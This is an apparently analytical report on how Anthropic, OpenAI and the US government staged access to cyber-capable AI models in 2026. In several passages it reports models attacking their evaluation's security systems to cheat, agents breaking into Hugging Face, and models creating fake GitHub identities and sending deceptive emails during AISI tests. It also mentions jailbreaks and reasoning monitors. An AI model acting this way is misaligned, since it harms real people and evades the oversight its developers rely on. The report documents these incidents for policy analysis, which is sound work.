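A fix protects only the users who install it, and many take months to do so. But some benefits of early access last even after attackers have equally good models. For example, Glasswing partners can keep using Mythos to check new code before release, which keeps flaws out of the software.

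## How developers have widened access in stages

Anthropic first gave about 50 selected organizations access to its Mythos models. Eight months later, any individual who does security work can apply for access. OpenAI instead began with a program that individuals could join, then added more restricted levels above it as its models became better at hacking.

### Anthropic: from 50 organizations to individual applicants

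Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff first, on February 24, 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic reviewed the model's behavior for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely, a precaution it had never taken before. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public.

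Project Glasswing opened on April 7 with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also included more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might not deploy them safely, so defenders had to act first. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Its main safeguards were choosing who could join and setting terms that restricted members to cybersecurity.

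Anthropic picked the members itself, and some of the results were odd. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, had no access, even though some other government agencies were already using the model.

At the launch, Anthropic also said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview more widely, but that it hoped to do so with models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would try the new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model first, because a failure there would do less harm.

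On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that in most cases a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not check how well they fit the description.

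On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its statements about safeguards in the preceding weeks are hard to reconcile. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On May 28, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), it spoke of "swift progress" on these safeguards. On June 2, it again wrote that it had not yet developed them.

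Anthropic may have finished the work that week, but it more likely met its condition by blocking more requests. On June 2 it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes the company as saying it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days.

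Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to only a small number of Glasswing partners. It was working on a program for other vetted users but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Within days, a US government order led Anthropic to take both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. On July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

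In August, Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security, which gives them only the model's results. It also announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their own products, and that the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) would soon include Mythos for defensive work such as confirming vulnerabilities.

The three-tier program that opened on October 6 went further than that plan by also letting approved red teams use Mythos to develop exploits. It gave individuals access to Mythos for defensive work. It also added safeguards, which were the login rules, user limits and data retention described earlier.

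As of early December, the public can use Fable 5.2, and CVP members at every tier can use Mythos 5.2. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic's program rules don't include a membership count, so outsiders cannot tell how close membership is to that number.

### OpenAI: narrower levels for stronger models

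OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Users could join without an invitation by passing an identity and trust check. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, came next.

In May, OpenAI opened a limited preview of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, whose authorized requests could still be refused under TAC. It verified and monitored these users more strictly, and also wanted to learn from them where its vetting and safeguards needed to be tighter. OpenAI expected to widen access as its identity checks, use limits and monitoring improved, but did not say how good they had to be.

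Daybreak opened the same month, and OpenAI split it into the Blue and Red tiers in August. OpenAI had also strengthened the public safeguards for GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers that use the model's internal activations and by covering more of the jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request.

OpenAI then had to decide what to do with Astra, which it suspected of having reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model is at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

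- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI had built a test of recent Chrome flaws because the model might have seen ExploitBench's answers in training. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model.

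OpenAI had to guard against the model attacking systems on its own, as well as against people misusing it. During an earlier evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had paused some training for two weeks afterward. OpenAI built a test in which models faced extremely hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' tendencies, not how often customers would see such attacks.

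For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and added monitors that read its reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorized. The public got this version on September 3. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue members.

This reverses the order Anthropic followed in the spring, when selected defenders had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got a model of its class. Most defenders got Astra at the same time as everyone else, with the same blocks. OpenAI did not say what the testers had to show before Blue members could follow them, or when that would happen. As of November 30, Blue members could still use the newest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, only with its standard safeguards, and organizations needed approval beyond Red to use GPT-6 Cyber.

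### The criteria behind each decision

Both companies gave reasons for their decisions, but they had rarely published the criteria in advance:

| Decision | Stated criterion | Published in advance? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April | Members build or maintain critical software | No | No, Anthropic chose them |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, May | Users protect critical infrastructure | No | No, OpenAI chose them |
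| Glasswing expansion, June | An attack on the member's code could be catastrophic | No | Partly, from Anthropic's estimates of people affected |
| Public Fable 5, June | Safeguards block the most dangerous outputs | Yes, in April | No pass mark |
| Mythos in Claude Security, August | Users get results and cannot prompt the model | No | The design is checkable, the remaining risk is a judgment |
| Three-tier CVP, October | Applicants supply set evidence and attest to security controls | No | Mostly, for each applicant |
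| Astra rated Critical, September | Either of the two capability conditions | Yes | Partly |
| Astra's public release, September | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes | No pass mark |

The criteria for restricting a model are clearer than those for opening access to it. Even the Critical threshold leaves room for judgment, because it requires exploits in "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reported how often Astra refused requests in jailbreak tests, but it had not stated a minimum refusal rate for release.

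Anthropic had even less of a rule to follow when it withheld Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic wrote in the system card that the policy was not the reason for the decision. No published rule required the restriction, so there was no set point at which it should end.

There is a reasonable case for relying on judgment. In April nobody knew what safeguards would be sufficient for such a model, and a threshold chosen then might have been wrong by June. A fixed test would also give developers an incentive to train their classifiers to pass it. But when a company decides by judgment, outsiders can't show that it has broken its own rule. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes selective access as a way to control the most capable models while still making money from them, and each expansion brings in paying customers.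 Outsiders therefore have reason to want a criterion they can check, such as a set number of hours in which independent testers fail to get a working exploit out of the public version.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, including about 400 of those serious flaws. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release. But Anthropic's update did not include the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

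The partners' descriptions of the work also differed from the headline figures. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Cloudflare still needed people to review many false alarms, especially in C and C++ programs. Cloudflare also found that other frontier models identified some of the same bugs but could not finish turning them into exploits. Part of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have been available from models that anyone could use.

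More detailed figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the totals for May 22 to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to November 2:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
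|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched flaws at a faster rate than in the spring, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November. The outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

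These totals are rough. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and some are probably mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. The "real" findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

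In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) checked the figures about five months after the launch. Anthropic's dashboard then counted 421 patched flaws, but its public ledger of individual findings listed only 202 as fixed. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so these findings may not be typical. But the outside firms reached a similar result in May, when they confirmed 62.4% of Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings.

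Garrity doubted Anthropic's rate of real findings because the ledger held more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a replacement.

### Why the counts do not show lower risk

Even a perfect count of the flaws defenders have removed would not show that software had become safer, because the risk depends on the flaws that remain and on whether attackers can find them.

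Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 100. If an attacker's model finds five of the original flaws at random, the chance that defenders have fixed all five is about one in 100,000, so the attacker will almost certainly get in. But if similar models tend to find the same flaws, the 100 fixed flaws may include all five. The value of the fixes depends on this overlap, which the dashboard does not measure. The 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed show that separate searches sometimes find the same flaws, but not how often.

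Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them also creates a danger, because someone could leak or steal the reports before the flaws are fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that the period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks".

Better evidence would come from the software itself. Anthropic could scan the same programs again with a stronger model and report whether it finds fewer serious flaws than in similar programs outside the project. Independent testers could attack partners' systems before and after the project. A fall in real attacks on the covered software would be the most convincing evidence, but it would take years to separate the project's effect from other changes.

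### The confidentiality rule

Anthropic promised at Glasswing's launch to share what it learned with the whole industry, but the early agreements required members to keep their discoveries confidential. A spokesperson told Computing that members had asked for this protection.

Confidentiality makes sense for a flaw that nobody has fixed, since a warning can also reach attackers. But large companies use much of the same software as small ones, so a member that found a weakness in a shared component could repair its own systems while a hospital using it knew nothing about the weakness. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent threats.

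Anthropic relaxed the rule while the program still had about 50 members. Members may now share findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, industry groups, maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices. The new rule does not require them to warn anyone, so a small organization still depends on a member choosing to warn it.

### What a restricted stage can prove about misuse

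The arithmetic gives very little support to a developer who argues that a model is ready for the public because its vetted users did no harm with it.

Suppose 3,000 people use a restricted model and none misuses it. If a fraction *p* of such people would misuse it, the chance of seeing no misuse among *n* independent users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 users, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

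That assumes the developer would notice every case. If its monitoring catches only half of all misuse, finding nothing among 3,000 users is consistent with a rate of up to 0.2%. The limits are much looser for small groups:

| Users with no detected misuse | Upper limit if monitoring catches everything | Upper limit if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
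| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

Among 100 million public users, a misuse rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 people, and 0.2% would mean 200,000. These are upper limits, and the real numbers could be far lower, but a clean record among 3,000 users cannot rule them out. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million users, too many for a restricted stage.

The calculation also wrongly treats the 3,000 as a random sample of the people who will use the model later. The developer chose them because they seemed honest, and they know it is watching them. Someone planning an attack may prefer to wait for the public release. Accounts within one company are not independent, since a single thief or corrupt manager could misuse many of them. A few months without incident are also weak evidence of what the same users will do over several years.

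A misuse rate also doesn't measure how much damage each case would do. For example, one user who shuts down a hospital network would do more harm than a thousand who try to break into a friend's email.

The public version, Fable, also relies for its safety on classifiers that Glasswing members mostly did without, and members had no reason to try to trick the model. Amazon had been a Glasswing partner since April, but its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, after the public release. Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on an Opus model was better suited to testing them, because the public could attack them there and anyone who got past them would reach a weaker model.

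### What developers can learn from a restricted stage

A developer can learn a lot about false blocks from a restricted stage. Nearly all requests from vetted security teams are legitimate, so nearly every block within their permitted work is a mistake. If 3,000 users each send 100 requests and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, the developer gets 1,500 examples. But the developer learns only about the work those users do. Glasswing's security teams had little reason to ask about hay fever or cancer, so their experience could not show how Fable 5's biology safeguards would affect patients and nurses.

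The developer can also use mock attacks to measure how much misuse its monitoring catches. It could have trusted testers run 100 of them from approved accounts without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 50, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 40% and 60%. If the developer detected no misuse among 3,000 users, it could use the 40% rate to put an upper limit of 0.25% on the share of users who misuse the model. The main weakness of this test is that real attackers may hide better than the testers. The developer also learns from this stage how many innocent users the monitors flag, and so how many reviewers a larger release would need.

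The main lessons from Glasswing have been about defensive value. Within seven weeks it was clear that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of securing software. Anthropic responded in June by promising to shift its support toward reporting flaws, fixing them and installing patches. In August it set up a $35 million fund for organizations that help open-source maintainers, with grants for patching as well as scanning. However, the grants are credits for using Claude, and some maintainers had told Anthropic that they lacked time.

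## How governments have taken part in deciding who gets access

Between April and August 2026, US officials repeatedly intervened in Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about who could use their strongest models. They used a legal power over a developer only once, in June, when the Commerce Department applied export law to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Otherwise they relied on objections, requests and a voluntary process.

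| Date (2026) | Government action | Legal power over the developer | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposes adding about 70 organizations to Mythos access | None cited | Anthropic added about 150 on June 2 |
| June 2 | Executive order calls for voluntary early access | None | No end date |
| June 12 | Requires a license for foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | June 26 for Mythos 5 at listed organizations, June 30 for everyone |
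| June 26 | Asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group | None cited | July 9 |
| Early August | Completes the voluntary framework | None | No end date |

### The April objection

In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organizations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials opposed the expansion because they feared misuse, especially after the unauthorized access through a contractor. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, was already using the model.

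Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Neither side published figures. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering raising more money, partly to pay for running Mythos at scale, so the officials' worry about compute was at least plausible. But the officials also had a conflict of interest, because the government wanted the service for itself while objecting to other customers.

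Officials cited no law that let them stop the expansion, but Anthropic still had reason to listen to them. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the White House was considering a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the label. About five weeks later, Anthropic gave about 150 organizations access, twice as many as in the plan that officials had opposed, and neither side appears to have explained what changed.

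### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on the day of that expansion. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

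- A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

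The order's wording places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. The government would therefore get the model first, the partners second and the public last. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last.

Trump also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had no access to Mythos in April, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Part of the government's role was therefore to widen access to defenders whom developers might overlook.

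An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. This one also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The order does not ban licensing, however, because another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

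The order doesn't penalize companies that don't take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being selected as trusted partners.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9. In the weeks before, US government testers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had received explicit approval to deploy the model.

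At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic and told it to withdraw both models because of a national security threat. The source said the caller gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

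The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, unless they were lawful residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Business customers would also have struggled to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company would have to find every internal tool and AI agent that passed requests to the models and work out which foreign employees could reach them. Glasswing did not solve this problem, because Anthropic had selected organizations without checking the nationality of each employee.

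### Whether export law covers access to a model

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." The department usually publishes its rules, but it can also use a private "is informed" letter, as Lutnick did, to tell a company that a particular export now needs a license.

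He relied on a regulation covering goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Lawyers doubted that either covered the case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. The regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to Canadians and Britons as well as Russians.

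Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defense that the risk of distillation makes access to a model's answers as good as access to the technology. It responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of reconstruction should be enough for a chatbot if it is not enough for other software. But distillation has proved practical on a large scale, so a court might not accept the comparison.

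Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The controls ended a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were legal.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the procedure and asked Lutnick for his evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Without that review, an order can go out in an afternoon, but it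 also means that no other department had to agree before one secretary took a product away from all its users.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Several sources said the government had told the company that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order, and they believed Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the concerns seriously. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the first call contained only a demand to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

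Many security experts thought the underlying problem was minor. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. He called the order "about the dumbest thing" the administration could do if it wanted to stay ahead of China, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

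Based on the public facts, later tests support Stamos. Amazon's report included one working exploit demonstration, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

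The government may have had other evidence. Kessler testified that it makes its own assessments of frontier models and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", but it has not published such an assessment. The complaint about Anthropic's attitude does not substitute for that evidence. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns the risk that technology will reach foreign military intelligence, and a company's slowness to cooperate is evidence of that risk only if it leaves a real weakness open.

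The White House adviser David Sacks partly blamed Anthropic, saying that Dario Amodei had alarmed Washington in April by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he granted that there was "some truth to it". A developer that tells officials its model is too dangerous for the public should expect them to want a say in its release, but that does not justify officials making the decision without publishing their reasons.

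### Two lists of approved users

On June 26, the government partly lifted the order. Lutnick attached a list of organizations, called Annex A, that could use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, which removed the need to check each worker's nationality. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the change let Anthropic serve more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

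According to GovConWire, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" but did not give the criteria for choosing the organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Organizations therefore had no published standard to meet to get on the list, and no assurance that they could keep using the model once they were on it.

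The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, even though Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known institutions more than classifiers to screen use by the general public, which is also the reasoning behind trusted-access tiers. But if the jailbreak exposed only capabilities that weaker models also have, keeping Fable offline did not make anyone safer.

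OpenAI announced its own restricted release the same day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the model to the government before launch and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners. OpenAI cited no legal order. Chief executive Sam Altman had spoken with Lutnick about the release two days before the announcement.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. News reports said the government approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. If OpenAI only reported the customers, the company still decided who got access.

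OpenAI's own rules did not require this restriction. In the company's tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI rated the model below its Critical threshold. The company acknowledged that such tests could not capture every way the model could be used, and it had its own reasons to start with a preview, such as checking whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. But OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. It accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a general release.

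OpenAI had a commercial reason to object to any delay, but its point about defenders still holds. Only about 20 customers had access, so even most large operators of critical infrastructure had to wait. The case for the delay depends on what testing accomplished during it, and the government has not published results that would show this.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate frontier AI, accused the administration of deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law or oversight. The lists gave her grounds for concern, since outsiders could not tell whether a company was missing because it posed a risk, had not asked, or lacked contacts in Washington. That does not prove favoritism, and the government restricted both leading developers within the same month. However, its conflict with Anthropic over military use of Claude made its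 motives for restricting that company harder to judge.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick ended the license requirement for both Anthropic models on June 30 in a letter seen by Reuters, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

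Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It had offered some of this cooperation before the dispute, but afterward it also faced the threat of a new order if officials were dissatisfied.

When the license requirement ended, Anthropic did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to everyone who had been using Mythos models. It restored access for a set of US organizations and said, without giving a date, that it was still coordinating with the government to reach the other members of Glasswing, in the US and abroad. Officials thus kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal restriction ended.

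OpenAI's restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran further tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI began the public launch on July 9. When Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission to launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was entirely up to the companies.

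This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, which no order covered, but in practice OpenAI held back the model at the government's request and released it after the government finished testing. Anthropic's experience also shows that informal approval gives a developer little assurance. If its source is right, officials approved Fable 5's release and then forced the model offline three days later.

Kessler was more direct about the pressure on companies. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the executive order's process. A developer that believes him may treat the voluntary process as compulsory, even though courts have not confirmed that the bureau has this power.

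### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. On August 4, officials went through it with AI companies at a meeting but did not let them copy or photograph it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies outside the meeting had to rely on news reports.

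According to people briefed on it, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part. The officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so that the tests would apply to something close to the final product.

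Axios reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them once released. Nobody could enforce such a restriction, but the excluded models include some of those most likely to give attackers the same capabilities without vetting. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

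Keeping the capability tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. That reason does not extend to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which would tell an attacker much less. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers also fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

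In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to begin the process, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. The White House said it was still working with companies on how to carry out the framework.

### Government review inside Anthropic's programs

The government also has a continuing role in two of Anthropic's access programs. This role is clearest in the Cyber Verification Program, where the government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants can read Anthropic's requirements for that tier, but the government's criteria are not public. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said which agency takes part, whether it can veto an applicant, or whether applicants can respond to its concerns. Anthropic cites no law that requires the review, though the June agreement to cooperate on protocols for future models may have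 encouraged it.

Less is known about the government's part in the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic describes a partnership, which could mean that officials review each applicant or only that they helped set the rules. Officials who reviewed applicants would add evidence that Anthropic lacks, such as intelligence about an institution; otherwise, Anthropic would apply the rules using whatever evidence applicants provide.

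Government review could also require foreign applicants to reveal sensitive information to US officials. A European grid operator seeking Specialized Access, for example, might have to show them what it planned to test, from which they could learn where it suspected its systems were weak. Some allied companies would accept that in return for the model, but other companies' governments might forbid them to share the information.

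### Access for allies

The June restrictions showed allied governments that the US government could cut off a tool their defenders had begun to use. European officials and others told Semafor that this dependence frustrated them. The June 26 list did not help foreign organizations, even though some maintain software that Americans use.

US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An adversary can gain access through an ally's company, and an American developer may know little about that company's owners or suppliers. This security concern supports checking particular companies, but it does not explain an order that treated every foreigner alike.

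Britain has had the best-documented access of any foreign government, through AISI's voluntary agreements with developers. AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and in July it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber classifiers turned off. As reported, the June 12 order made no exception for Britons, so it presumably interrupted AISI's work on Anthropic's models. AISI's access lets the British government learn what a model can do, but it does not give a British hospital's security team permission to use the model for defense.

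Government testing has risks too. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during AISI's July tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and did not fully understand why they turned to real targets. It then built tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that receives a model without its usual safeguards therefore needs controls as strict as those a developer would demand of a vetted customer.

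The European Union has relied more on law. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and requires those with the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. These duties let European authorities learn about and influence how developers manage risk, but they do not entitle a European bank or power company to a model that a developer has reserved for vetted users.

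Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners under the August framework. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. An ally that wants early access for its defenders still has to negotiate with the developer, and perhaps with the US government, without knowing what standard either will apply.

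## Whether access tiers can support a staged approval regime

In June 2026, US officials twice intervened in decisions about who could use a new model and published no standard either time. A staged approval regime would put such decisions under a known rule. An authority would permit release to one group, set conditions, and use the evidence from that group to decide whether to permit release to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI already release models in steps, but each company decides for itself when to take the next step.

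The United States has restricted some medicines in a similar way for decades, by letting only certified doctors prescribe them or only registered patients take them.

### How the FDA restricts access to a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Some drugs help patients for whom nothing else works but can also cause birth defects or kill. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can approve such a drug on the condition that its manufacturer controls who prescribes, dispenses or takes it:

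1. The FDA concludes that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks only with restrictions. It can reach this conclusion at approval or later, when it learns of a new risk.
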